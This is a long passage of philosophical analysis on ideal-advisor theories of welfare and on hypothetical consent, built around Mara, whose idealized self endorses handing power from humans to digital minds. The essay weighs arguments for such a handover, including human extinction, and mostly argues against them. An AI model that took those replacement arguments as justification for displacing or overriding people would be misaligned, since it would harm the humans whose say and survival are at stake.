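They are right to concede it. Suppose a hundred Maras sit in the parliament, and ninety of them have spent a thousand subjective years enjoying lives that no human could have. If those ninety look down on human life, counting votes won't correct their bias. The other ten, who have had only a few extra weeks to think, might save humanity by trading away their votes on every other subject, or they might not have enough votes to trade. The result depends on who gets a seat, so whoever chooses the members must already have a view about which of them can judge Mara's life fairly.

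Muehlhauser and Williamson also point out that an AI would use this procedure to *estimate* what is valuable for a person, whereas an ideal advisor theory defines it. An estimate can be somewhat inaccurate and still be useful. This answers many philosophical puzzles about idealization well, but a bias shared by most of the parliament is more than a small inaccuracy, and nobody could correct it after humans had died out.

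### Requiring the advisor to care

Darwall's rational care theory, presented in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), defines welfare in terms of care. Something is good for a person if one should want it for her, for her sake, insofar as one cares about her. Darwall adds "for her sake" because it seems possible to want someone to do well without caring about her. Mill thought people could come to want money for itself because they associate it with the things it buys, and Darwall suggests that a wish for somebody's welfare could arise in a similar way. Someone with only that wish would be disappointed if the person suffered, while someone who cared about her would be sad on her behalf.

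Darwall's theory deals well with people who don't care about themselves. A depressed man may know he would be better off going out with friends but prefer to stay in bed, because he doesn't think he is worth caring for. A man who loathes himself may avoid something because it would benefit him. Their preferences don't determine what is good for them, and more information might not change those preferences. Similarly, if Mara's idealized self despises her or is indifferent to her, its preferences don't determine what is good for her. We have to ask what someone who cared about her should want for her. The digital minds' gains count only insofar as they benefit Mara.

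The obvious objection is that caring about someone seems to mean wanting her to fare well, so Darwall's definition of welfare is circular. He replies that he doesn't need to define care, because he thinks it is a natural psychological state that we can recognize in people, much as our ancestors recognized water before anyone knew its chemistry. He also notes that we explain someone's desire for a friend's good by saying that he cares about her, but never the reverse.

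This reply only partly works. If care has no essential connection with welfare, someone could care deeply about a friend and have no interest in whether she is all right, which hardly seems like caring. If the connection is essential, the account again seems circular. A circular account can still be informative, as when a dictionary explains "buy" using "sell", and Darwall doesn't claim to reduce welfare to plain facts, since his definition contains the word "should". But Railton wanted to explain a person's good in terms of natural facts, so he can't adopt Darwall's repair without giving up a large part of that project.

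Circularity matters less if we want the idealized self to advise us about a person's good rather than define it. A patient can look for a doctor who cares about her health without having a theory of health. But Mara would need some idea of her own good to tell whether her idealized self cares about it, and she could then use the same idea to judge the handover herself.

Requiring the idealized self to care also doesn't ensure that it applies the right standards. Darwall imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him might agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether this illusion is good for him. Likewise, an idealized self could care deeply about Mara and still regard her pride in human self-government as something like the novelist's pride in his sales. Darwall would say that the idealized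 self is wrong if what it wants for Mara isn't what one *should* want for her, but we can't tell from his theory alone whether Mara or her idealized self is right.

Darwall's distinction between care and respect gives Mara some further protection. When a toddler refuses broccoli, the refusal matters to his parents mainly as a sign of how unpleasant he will find it. Once he grows up, his will matters in its own right, and parents who consider only his good are being paternalistic. Mara's advisor could therefore believe that the handover would benefit her and still have a reason not to press it on her. But that reason concerns how to treat her and doesn't show that the advisor is wrong about her welfare.

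### What people with impairments say about their lives

Sobel's objection draws on the horror people feel at the thought of living with severe brain damage, and research on disability suggests being cautious about trusting that sort of reaction. In *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994) asked 233 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 percent thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 percent of a group of people with such injuries said they were. Seventeen percent of the staff expected their quality of life to be average or better, while 86 percent of the injured group rated theirs that way. The staff treated injured people for a living, and presumably many of them cared about their patients, but neither contact nor caring was enough to make their expectations match what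 the injured group reported.

The injured group included only people who had survived, and some may have overstated their happiness to the interviewers. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) reduced the second problem by asking about moods as they happened. For a week, handheld computers prompted 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age and background to report their moods at unpredictable moments. The patients were about as happy as the healthy group, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse.

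A defender of full information can reply that these observers didn't know enough. Mara's idealized self would know how quickly people adapt and what Mara feels each morning, so it wouldn't make the nurses' mistake. This is a strong reply, so we can't infer from their mistake that an all-knowing judge would undervalue Mara's life.

But experience doesn't always bring the two ratings together. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) found in *Misremembering Colostomies?* that people who no longer had a colostomy rated life with one lower than current patients did. Their position is roughly the idealized self's, since they had lived with the condition and no longer did. They may have misremembered it, as the title suggests, whereas the idealized self would remember perfectly. Still, the finding gives some support to Sobel's worry that people look down on a condition once they have escaped it.

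Spinal injuries, dialysis and colostomies mostly leave a person's intelligence intact, so the comparison with brain damage needs care. Dementia is a closer case. Bioethicists discuss Margo, a patient with dementia who wants treatment for a new and potentially fatal illness, although years earlier she said she wouldn't want her life saved if she developed dementia. The younger Margo resembles an idealized self that finds the actual person's condition intolerable. Arguably, the younger Margo should have the last word because this is her life too, and she spent decades shaping it. Mara's idealized self shares her past, so it could make a similar claim about the years up to now. But the younger Margo was a real person deciding about her own future, whereas the idealized self is only someone Mara might have become.

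Patients' contentment also doesn't prove that their impairments leave them no worse off. People can be happy on dialysis and still badly want a new kidney, and they can adapt to injustice or poverty that somebody ought to remove. So Mara's contentment is good evidence that her life is worth living, but not that it is as good as a digital one. An idealized self that thinks her life isn't worth living should have to explain what she has missed.

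## Can one mind compare all the lives it must judge?

An idealized self that wishes Mara well, and doesn't look down on her, still has to know what the lives it compares are like. Mill thought that only people who had tried two pleasures could judge between them. In his 1994 paper, Sobel applied a similar thought to whole lives, and he defended two claims that are hard to reconcile with a single informed judge:

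1. Nobody can value some lives accurately without having experienced them.
2. Experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another as she would have if she had come to it fresh.

A woman who has fished out of the same harbor since she was fifteen might have a good life partly because she has never seriously wanted a different one. Someone who moves there after twenty years of touring with a band may learn to fish and love it, but she will experience it as a quiet life after a loud one. If only someone formed by the fishing life can value it properly, and the same is true of touring, then apparently no one person can value both properly.

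### Report, sequence and amnesia

A complete written report on each life would be the simplest way to inform the idealized self, but it may not be enough, because experience seems to teach things that descriptions can't. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and who seems to learn something when she first sees red. David Lewis replied that she gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red, but no new facts. Even if Lewis is right, an idealized self that can't imagine a life is badly placed to judge it. It would also read the report with its own tastes, just as a man who hates crowds could read a perfect description of a carnival and still be glad he wasn't there.

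The idealized self could instead live the lives one after another and remember them all. Sobel objects that nobody could sample all of her possible first kisses this way, since after the first few she would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone. In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) uses President Kennedy's assassination to illustrate the problem. If all the sampled lives include 1963, the news can be a shock only in the first one.

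Amnesia might solve this. Before each life begins, the idealized self forgets everything, and after the last one all the memories come back. Sobel raises two difficulties. First, suddenly remembering a life from a point of view very unlike the one it was lived from may be a poor guide to what living it was like. Someone who has lost her faith can remember that prayer used to comfort her, but the memory may now embarrass her. Second, getting so many lives back at once might drive the idealized self mad. We could stipulate that it stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane might be too different from Mara to speak for her.

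The worry about madness is weaker than the worry about memory, because it depends on how fragile human minds are, and a sturdier mind might cope. The worry about memory would remain even for a mind that forgot nothing, because remembering perfectly how prayer felt doesn't determine how much that feeling should matter to someone who no longer believes.

Sobel also points out that a person's outlook changes with age, so there is an idealized Mara at twenty and another at fifty, and they may give different advice. We can't just pick the oldest and most experienced one, because if Mara is thirty-five now, she could still become many different old women, each with her own idealized version.

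### Two lives in two orders

Suppose an idealized self has to compare a life as a village potter with a life as a diplomat. It would give pottery 60 points and diplomacy 70 if it experienced each without having lived the other. But whichever life it lives first shapes its tastes and lowers its score for the other by 20 points. Decades of pottery would make diplomacy seem shallow, and decades of diplomacy would make village life seem cramped.

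| Order | Pottery | Diplomacy | Preferred life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pottery first | 60 | 50 | Pottery |
| Diplomacy first | 40 | 70 | Diplomacy |

Both advisors have lived both lives, and neither has made a mistake. If a person's good is whatever her fully informed self would want for her, pottery is better for her according to one advisor and worse according to the other. A theorist who wants a single verdict has to choose the order in which an advisor lives the lives, and the requirement of full information doesn't help with that choice. Ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Carlsmith doubts idealization procedures partly for this kind of reason.

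The order changes the verdict only when the difference between the fresh scores, *h* and *d*, is smaller than *p*, the number of points the second life loses. Here the difference is 10 and *p* is 20. If diplomacy had a fresh score of 90, it would win 70 to 60 when it came second and 90 to 40 when it came first. When a life greatly changes the person who lives it, *p* is large, so the order decides many comparisons.

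Sobel's ice cream experimenter varied the order of the samples, and one could do the same with lives and average the scores. Pottery would get 50 and diplomacy 60. Averaging makes sense for ice cream, because a trace of toothpaste on the tongue has nothing to do with which flavor the taster likes. But a life of pottery leaves behind tastes and loyalties that the potter may consider the best thing about her, so it's not obvious that we should treat them as a contaminant.

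A change of outlook can also have nothing to do with order. Shemmer imagines an idealized self that undergoes a religious conversion. Its information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, so another idealized self could have had the same information and remained an atheist. After converting, the idealized self wants the actual person to convert too, though that would be unreasonable from her own point of view.

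We can't conclude from the amnesia version's fresh scores of 60 and 70 that diplomacy is the better life, because the 60 comes from someone with a potter's standards and the 70 from someone with a diplomat's. Somebody still has to decide how the two scores compare, as with marks that two teachers have given to different exams.

### The advisor who could be anyone

Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could be in a position to make that decision for every life. Norlin explains that choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, requires becoming a different person, because it means deciding which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. A normal person has to be sympathetic already to appreciate the first life fully, and obtuse to appreciate the second. An advisor who could fully appreciate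 both would have to change its psychology to suit each life, and Rosati doubts that it would still have a character of its own on which to base a preference.

According to the argument, the idealized Mara will appreciate some lives much better than others if it keeps Mara's character, but if it gives up that character to appreciate them all, it will have no basis for choosing among them.

Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to puzzles, not that one is impossible. In Shemmer's stricter version of the argument, the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time to compare the ways of experiencing an event, but occupying one excludes occupying the other. He thinks this version succeeds against Railton's view as it is usually stated.

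Campbell concedes that nobody could fully share a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But he notes that nobody can taste chocolate and strawberry separately at the same moment either, and people often compare them by remembering one while tasting the other or by going back and forth. He also thinks an obtuse advisor could learn what a sympathetic life is like, because while experiencing that life it would notice whatever the sympathetic person notices. Its obtuseness could distort only its later memories, which it could correct by returning to that life.

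This seems right as far as it goes, but Campbell's advisor has an easier question to answer, namely which life *felt* more satisfying. It compares the lives in pairs, giving two points for a win and one for a tie, and ranks them by their totals. Campbell remarks that a lab rat might manage these comparisons by pressing levers. Since the satisfaction is already there in each life, he expects different advisors to agree about it.

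Campbell doesn't claim that they would agree about which life to *want*. The most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and he hopes that most people, once idealized, would still not want it for themselves. To say what it wants for Mara, the advisor has to weigh satisfaction against everything else, and that requires a character. Campbell allows that the demand for a standpoint applies more naturally to Railton's theory, on which the advisor's reactions determine what is good.

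Noggle considers whether the idealized self could be just a picturesque way of describing a combination of the preferences a person would have under every personality she might develop. Noggle himself, for example, could become more spiritual and want a life of meditation, or more worldly and want to leave philosophy for an M.B.A. In a footnote, he suggests that the most sensible way to choose between such desires is by their strength. That would avoid the need for a chameleon-like self, but it seems unfair to the meditator, whose desire might lose partly because he had spent years learning to want things less intensely.

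### The same facts, told differently

Two idealized selves could also disagree after living identical lives in the same order, if they took in other facts in different ways. Brandt wanted people to confront their desires with the relevant information as vividly as possible. In "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), J. David Velleman argued that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how they are represented. There may be no single most vivid representation of them.

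In Mara's case, one presentation might be a chart showing how many digital lives the world's energy could support, and another might be a film of the last primary school closing. Both can be accurate and even convey the same population figures, but someone who learned about the handover mainly from the chart might well favor it, while someone who learned mainly from the film might not.

A defender could say that a perfect reasoner would notice that both presentations contain the same facts and wouldn't let the difference affect it. But noticing this doesn't tell the reasoner which reaction to keep. Its calm in front of the chart may have been clarity or a failure to take in what the numbers meant. Showing it both presentations doesn't obviously help either, because it has to see them in some order and spend some time on each.

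Velleman adds that no actual person could know everything unless her mind changed a good deal, and that many different changes would be enough. Engineers might give Mara a vast memory, let her think a thousand times faster, or remove her capacity for boredom so that she could get through the material. Each of these could affect what she wants. What Mara would want if she knew everything may therefore depend on which change we imagine, just as what she would have been like if she had grown up abroad depends on the country.

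### A life no human has led

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices whose outcomes a person can't picture in advance. In her best-known example, someone can choose to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it tell her that it's wonderful, but that she can't understand it while she is human. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about or how she sees herself. Tasting durian for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a child is often both. Before a choice like that, a person can't work out what the outcome will be like for her, and other people's enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence because the experience has changed them too.

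Full information works for an experience like tasting durian, because Mara's idealized self can try it and report back. But if an experience is also personally transformative, her idealized self can learn from it only by being changed. Mara then gets her report from someone the experience has already changed, as she would if she asked a vampire what it is like to be one.

The life of a digital mind is a more extreme case. If the idealized self spends 10,000 subjective years as such a mind and 80 as Mara, Mara's life makes up less than 1 percent of its past. A digital mind might also exist as a thousand copies at once. The idealized self could live through the copies one at a time, but it would not learn what it is like to be one of a thousand copies living at the same time.

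Changing from one kind of life to the other might also be easier in one direction. Suppose the scores measure everything the idealized self cares about, not just pleasure, and that it gives human life 75 and digital life 70 when it experiences each without having lived the other first. If it lives as a human first, digital life loses 20 points because it seems strange. If it lives as a digital mind first, human life loses 50 because going back to a slow and forgetful brain is awful. It then prefers human life by 75 to 50 if it was human first, and digital life by 70 to 25 if it was digital first. Averaging across the two orders gives human life 50 and digital life 60, which reverses the original ranking. Sobel's worry that an idealized self might think the actual person better off dead could arise in much the same way.

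A defender of replacement can reply that 70 is far too low. If a super-beneficiary's life deserves a score of 1,000, penalties of 20 or 50 make no difference, and every order gives the same answer. This is a good reply if the scores measure satisfaction, because Campbell's method would then probably put the digital mind well ahead. But someone shaped by a human life may care about raising children or doing work that other people need. By those standards, a mind with very easily satisfied desires might not score highly, however many it satisfies. To justify the 1,000, the defender has to say whose standards it is based on.

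Paul suggests that people can rationally make transformative choices by asking whether they want to *discover* what the new life is like and who they will become. Mara could ask this about the small-share version of replacement, though she would discover only what it is like to live under digital rule. In the extinction version, no human would be left to make the discovery.

### How much does the comparison require?

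People sensibly reject many things they have never experienced, such as burning to death or moving to Antarctica. In a 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa defended full-information theories along these lines, arguing that a judge can assess a life accurately without adopting the point of view of the person who lives it. Campbell likewise thinks critics ask for more precision than any ordinary comparison provides. He lets his idealized advisor call two lives roughly equal when it can't tell them apart.

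This reply is strongest when the question is Mara's own welfare. Full-information theorists usually ask about the lives available to a person, and unless Mara can upload herself, the life of a digital mind isn't available to her. So her idealized self only has to compare her life under human rule with her life under digital rule. Both are human lives, with the same sister and garden in them, and neither has to turn her into someone who can't appreciate the other. Sobel's two claims cause much less trouble here than they do for the fisherwoman and the musician.

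But the endorsement in Mara's case may depend on what the digital minds would gain, and then the idealized self has to put a value on their lives. Mara loses 50 in the earlier example, so the idealized self endorses the handover if the digital being's gain, multiplied by the weight *w* it gives that being's welfare, is more than 50. Suppose that idealized selves formed in different orders put the gain anywhere between 200 and 5,000. If they all set *w* at 0.5, the lowest product is 100, so they all endorse the handover despite disagreeing about the gain. If they all set *w* at 0.1, the products range from 20 to 500, and only some of the selves endorse it.

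They would probably also use different weights. A self that has spent 10,000 years as a digital mind would likely estimate a higher gain and care more about those who receive it. Selves at the other extreme might combine a gain of 200 with a weight of 0.1. Because the gain and the weight tend to rise and fall together, unanimity is harder to reach than if only one varied.

Muehlhauser and Williamson think the advisor doesn't have to be one mind. In their parliament of idealized selves, no member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and voting settles conflicts between members. They admit that no member will have enough experience to compare its own life with all the others, so members may misjudge what their lives are worth. They think such errors might ruin a definition of a person's good but not an estimate of it. They also warn that if most of a person's possible lives would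 drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". Simulating the members accurately enough might also create people to whom the AI would have obligations.

The parliament does deal with the need for one mind to hold every life. It deals less well with order, since members who lived as potters first and members who lived as diplomats first can simply vote against each other. Voting can also bring in an order effect of its own. Suppose three idealized Maras rank the options as follows:

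- The first prefers human rule, then the small-share version, then extinction.
- The second prefers the small-share version, then extinction, then human rule.
- The third prefers extinction, then human rule, then the small-share version, because she thinks living on as pensioners would be the worst fate for humanity.

Human rule beats the small-share version, the small-share version beats extinction, and extinction beats human rule, each by two votes to one. If the parliament votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, any of the three can win, depending on which pair comes first. Trading votes might break the cycle, but the outcome would then depend on what else the members had to trade.

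The appeal to estimation also works only if there is something to estimate. If Mara's good consists in what her informed self would want, and her informed selves want different things, there may be no single answer for the parliament to approximate. Muehlhauser and Williamson can avoid this problem by saying that her good consists in something else, such as how satisfying her life is, or by accepting that in some cases neither option is better for her.

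In 2009 Sobel still thought informed desires were the most plausible basis for a theory of well-being, though he acknowledged that serious objections remained. He also wrote that an idealization loses its justification to the extent that it can't give a person an accurate forecast of her options. A good forecast of Mara's remaining years under digital rule seems possible, but a forecast of a digital mind's inner life may be available only to a judge who no longer has Mara's standards.

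The example has assumed that Mara has only one idealized self, which endorses the handover. If the versions that lived as digital minds first endorse it and the versions that lived as humans first don't, it is misleading to say either that her idealized self endorses it or that her idealized self rejects it. If all the versions endorse it, including those whose standards come almost entirely from human life, Mara can't dismiss the endorsement as an accident of the order in which they lived those lives.

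## Does an idealized self's agreement count as consent?

Suppose every version of Mara's idealized self endorses the handover, whichever life it lived first. A defender of replacement might say Mara has therefore agreed to it in the way that matters, even though the actual Mara keeps saying no. Whether this is right depends on what consent does and why people need it from each other.

### What consent does

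If Mara invites a neighbor to dinner, he may walk into her kitchen, but without her consent he would be trespassing. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, treats consent as a normative power, which is roughly an ability to change what people may or must do by deciding to change it. Similarly, someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch creates a duty to turn up, and someone who accepts an arbitrator gives the arbitrator a power to create further duties for her.

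A power, such as the power to consent, has its effect only if someone uses it. Mara can sell her house, but a buyer can't move in just because she would have accepted his offer. Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, gives the example of students who take books from a lecturer's shelf while the lecturer is away at a conference. The lecturer might well have agreed to lend them the books, but that doesn't make taking them legitimate.

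Yet people do appeal to hypothetical consent, and sometimes the appeal seems to work. Doctors normally need consent to give a blood transfusion, but it seems that they may give one to an unconscious patient who needs it, because she would have agreed if she had been conscious. In a case that Enoch bases loosely on Mill, a man is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back. The man resists, but he would have accepted being held back if he had known that the bridge was unstable. Some philosophers similarly defend the state's authority by arguing that its citizens would have consented to it if they had been rational.

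### Two objections to hypothetical consent

John Rawls defended his principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Enoch states the same objection to hypothetical consent, that consent you would have given doesn't count as consent, just as water that would have been here under other conditions doesn't help if you are thirsty.

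The other objection is that hypothetical consent has nothing left to do once we ask why the person would have given it. The unconscious patient would have agreed to the transfusion because she wants to live and cares about her family and her work. Those already look like good reasons to treat her. Enoch turns this thought into what he calls the Transitivity Argument:

1. An act is permissible in virtue of someone's hypothetical consent.
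2. She would give that consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the act is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the act.

One could deny the second premise by saying that she would consent for no reason at all. But we usually choose a hypothetical condition, such as being awake or well informed, because we expect the person to respond better to the relevant considerations under it. Denying the third premise seems hard to defend without explaining why the chain breaks. Enoch notes a possible equivocation. If the patient would agree for a bad reason, that reason explains her agreement only causally, whereas the first premise concerns what justifies the treatment. Hypothetical consent might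 also serve merely as evidence, as when a Christian asks what Jesus would do, but people who appeal to it usually want more than that.

Jeremy Waldron distinguishes between theories on which consent matters because it engages a person's will and theories on which it matters because it reflects her reasons. Enoch uses this distinction to set up a dilemma. If consent matters because of the will, the fact that Mara *would* have agreed shows only that her will would have been engaged. If it matters because of reasons, we can look at those reasons directly without considering her agreement.

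### When it doesn't matter why someone would agree

Enoch grants the first four steps of the argument and rejects the fifth. He compares hypothetical consent to a chemical property such as solubility in water, which several different physical structures could produce. A substance dissolves because of its structure. But if a biological process depends on the substance dissolving, and any of those structures would have worked equally well, then solubility explains the process better than the particular structure does.

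The same may be true of the unconscious patient. She might have agreed because she fears death, because she always obeys doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her whichever reason she would have had, then her hypothetical consent, which all three cases share, itself helps justify the treatment. Her love of life is also *her* reason to have the transfusion, whereas the doctors' reason may simply be that she would have agreed. Enoch presents this as a way to keep the question open. Anyone who relies on hypothetical consent still has to show that the person's reasons wouldn't matter in the case at hand.

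The bridge case passes this test easily, since we don't care why the man would turn back if he knew the bridge was unstable. The handover seems to fail it. Suppose Mara's idealized self agrees because it is bored with human beings, or because long bliss has left it caring about little else. Few people would give this agreement the weight they might give one that came from concern for minds that can suffer. A defender of replacement would want to know the idealized self's reasons first, and would then be relying on those reasons rather than on the agreement. Actual consent can be valid even when the reasons for it are poor, as it would be if Mara sold her house out of boredom.

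Hypothetical consent can also matter without making anything permissible. Enoch points out that someone who thinks boxing is wrong can still think it is worse to punch a person who never agreed to fight. He also mentions Cynthia Stark's view that hypothetical consent may affect a person's own reasons without changing how others may treat her. Similarly, Mara's idealized self might give her something to think about without giving anyone permission to do anything.

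### The Christian Scientist and the fear of needles

Suppose the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. Surviving would be as good for her as for any other patient, and she is equally unable to speak. Enoch is not sure whether the doctors may treat her, but he is quite sure that her religion makes some moral difference. The natural explanation is that the ordinary patient would have consented and the Christian Scientist would not have.

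That explanation can't be complete, because a patient with a terror of needles would also have refused. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the anxious patient once he is unconscious, but that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling whether or not she is conscious. He tries several ways of explaining the difference. What the two would say if awake doesn't distinguish them, since both would refuse. What they would say if rational doesn't either, because we can suppose that rationality would rid him of his fear and her of her religion. Their feelings afterward might not differ either. A religion might forbid accepting a transfusion without regarding it as bad to have had one, so the Christian Scientist could wake up content.

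Enoch's explanation is that the Christian Scientist's objection is deeper than the anxious patient's. The anxious patient may regard his fear as something that merely happens to him and wish he could get rid of it. The Christian Scientist wants to have her commitment and to act on it, and it is part of how she thinks of herself. Enoch takes this way of measuring depth, by a person's desires about her own desires, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He calls overriding a deep commitment an assault on the self. Overriding the fear of needles is much less serious, and doctors don't have to restrain the anxious patient once he passes out.

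One could object that only the person's deep commitments matter here, and that hypothetical consent is again irrelevant. Enoch answers partly that respecting a person's deep commitments, whatever they are, is very close to treating her as she would agree to be treated. He also describes a sincere but weak-willed Christian Scientist whose commitment conflicts with his hypothetical consent, because he would have given in and accepted the transfusion if he had been awake. His case seems different both from that of a believer who would have refused and from that of a patient with no such belief, which suggests that the commitment and the hypothetical consent both matter.

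Sarah Moss suggested to Enoch another case, closer to Mara's, in which an unconscious Christian Scientist would for some reason have lost his faith if he had been awake. Enoch doesn't know what to say about this case. But if hypothetical consent matters because it respects a person's deepest commitments, it is hard to see how it could still matter when the hypothetical condition removes those commitments. Mara's idealized self may agree to the handover only because idealization has removed or weakened her commitment to human self-government.

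Mara's objection could also be shallow. Perhaps she flinches at anything with a synthetic voice, is ashamed of flinching, and cares most about helping whoever can suffer. In that case, her idealized self's agreement might reflect what she cares about better than her own refusal does, and she would resemble the conscious patient who is afraid of needles. But in this example, she has built much of her life around human self-government and wants to keep caring about it.

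### Who has the last say

Deep commitments don't explain every case in which consent matters. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists. If she still keeps the salt from him, she violates his autonomy, because it's his body and he has the last say about what goes on his food. This is true even though none of his deep commitments is at stake.

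Enoch concludes that people have two concerns in mind when they talk about autonomy. Nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last say on one's own affairs. Actual consent can serve both. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because we can treat an unconscious person according to what she cares about most. It can't serve sovereignty, because once Enoch has decided to have salt, it makes no difference that he would have decided otherwise under other conditions.

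This explains why hypothetical consent seems important in some cases and absurd in others. The unconscious patient isn't trying to make a decision, so the main thing at stake is her commitments. With sex, people care enormously about having the final say, and what someone would have agreed to can't make up for a refusal. Enoch considers politics almost as clear a case. A dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deep commitments would have something in its favor, but it would still be a dictatorship. He calls accounts that base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

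Sovereignty may allow a little idealization. Enoch borrows Peter Railton's example of a composer who has apparently written a wrong note by accident. Someone who corrects the score may be respecting her decision about the music. But if the composer is in the room and insists that the note is right, changing it would not respect her sovereignty, even if the change made the piece more faithful to everything she values. The same applies to Mara, who is present and can speak for herself.

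A defender of replacement could object that Mara has the last say over her own body and property, but not over who governs several billion people, and that a fair vote might go against her. That's true, so her refusal isn't a veto. But if the justification for replacement is a vote, or justice towards digital minds, her idealized self's agreement plays no part in it. People who lose a vote have had their say and can campaign against the result, whereas hypothetical consent is supposed to make asking people unnecessary.

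Mara's idealized self endorses the handover, but we could also ask whether it wants anyone to carry it out while the actual Mara objects. Enoch raises this question about sex, where it seems very plausible that an ideal advisor would say no. He also reports Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took it without asking. An idealized Mara that still valued having a say might take the same view of the handover. If it said instead that her refusal should be ignored, that would be hypothetical consent to being overruled, which would raise the same problem as the original endorsement.

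Actual agreement can be defective too. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch argues that a preference is nonautonomous if an injustice played the right sort of role in producing it. If someone had wrongfully shut humans out of public life until Mara stopped wanting a part in it, her resulting "yes" would be suspect. A defender of replacement might challenge her "no" in the same way, perhaps by arguing that an unjust society taught her to despise digital minds. But if we discount her refusal, we have no answer from her, so we still don't have her agreement.

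### Mara silent and Mara refusing

The weight of an idealized self's agreement therefore depends on whether Mara has spoken and on how deep her objection is. It also seems to depend on whether anyone can undo the result, which Enoch doesn't discuss. A patient who wakes up after an unwanted transfusion can refuse the next one, so the doctors haven't taken away her later decisions. An irreversible handover takes away all of Mara's later decisions as well as this one.

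| Mara's position | Handover that humans could undo | Handover that nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, and would object only from a fear she disowns | Her idealized self's agreement gives some support to a trial | It gives much less support, and it would be better to wait and ask her |
| Silent, and would object from a deep commitment | The handover goes against who she is, but she can end it | The handover goes against who she is for good |
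| Refusing, from a fear she disowns | It overrides her say, though she can get it back | It overrides her say permanently |
| Refusing, from a deep commitment | It overrides her say and her commitment for a time | It overrides both permanently |

The defender's best case is in the first row, where Mara resembles a sleeping patient who fears needles, but the actual Mara belongs in the last row. The extinction version is irreversible once the last people have died. In the small-share version humans survive, but they could reverse it only if the digital minds, which would control nearly everything, let them.

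### "If she were awake" and "if she were fully rational"

When we say that Mara would agree if she were awake, we keep her beliefs, values and temperament the same and add only the ability to answer. When we say that she would agree if she knew the bridge was unstable, we change one belief. Both claims are still about a decision she would make, for reasons that might be sensible or silly.

Full rationality is a different sort of condition. Enoch suggests that when we ask what a citizen would agree to if he were rational, we may be asking about the reasons for agreeing rather than about his agreement. If Michael Smith is right that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in Mara's circumstances, her supposed agreement shows only that there is a good reason for the handover, and the Transitivity Argument applies fully.

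Enoch adds two qualifications. If being rational just means choosing effective means to one's ends, the condition doesn't bring in any particular reasons, and agreement under it might still count as the person's own. He also allows that a theorist might care only that the person has some good reason, whatever it is, and then the solubility reply would work again. The first qualification doesn't help replacement much, because better means-end reasoning doesn't change Mara's aim of human self-government. The second would need an argument that the content of the reason shouldn't matter when so much depends on it.

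The cases also differ in practice, because the sleeping patient usually wakes up and can then thank the doctors, complain or sue. The doctors know this when they guess what she would say. Nobody expects to meet the fully rational Mara, so the people who speak for her don't have to worry that she will object.

A test of full rationality would also justify far too much in ordinary life. If a doctor is convinced that no rational person would be a Christian Scientist, then the doctor, applying this test, would conclude that every Christian Scientist hypothetically consents to a transfusion, even one who is awake and refusing it.

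Lillehammer asks why we should seek consent even from people whose decisions are a poor guide to their own interests, such as someone with an addiction or early dementia. He considers answers based on education or treatment, since being asked can help a person become more capable or stay capable for longer, and answers based on respect for the person as a family member or fellow human being. None of these covers every case, and he doesn't think consent always overrides everything else. But if we owe it to people with failing judgment to ask for their consent, we surely owe it to Mara, whose only shortcoming is that she reasons less well than a being with unlimited powers.

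### Berlin's warning and a defense of paternalism

Isaiah Berlin's lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) describes how appeals to an idealized self can be used to justify coercion. People often think of themselves as divided between a higher, rational self and a lower, impulsive one. Someone who treats the higher self as the "real" one and claims to know what it wants can ignore what people actually say and bully them on behalf of their real selves. Berlin accepted that coercing people for the sake of something they would pursue if they were more enlightened, such as public health, is sometimes justifiable. He objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion, since their real selves have willed it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

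Berlin's distinction matters in practice for Mara. If the government admits it is overriding her, it has to say why, and it may have to compensate her or look for a gentler way. But it owes her no explanation if it says she has agreed at a deeper level.

Some philosophers defend a limited paternalism by appealing to a person's true or ideal self. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) describes Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old father of three who falls from a horse and is paralyzed from the neck down. A few days later he asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He understands his condition and has full capacity to decide. Two years earlier, however, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, because she and the children mattered most to him. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse his request for now, because the trauma has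 cut him off from the values he has long lived by.

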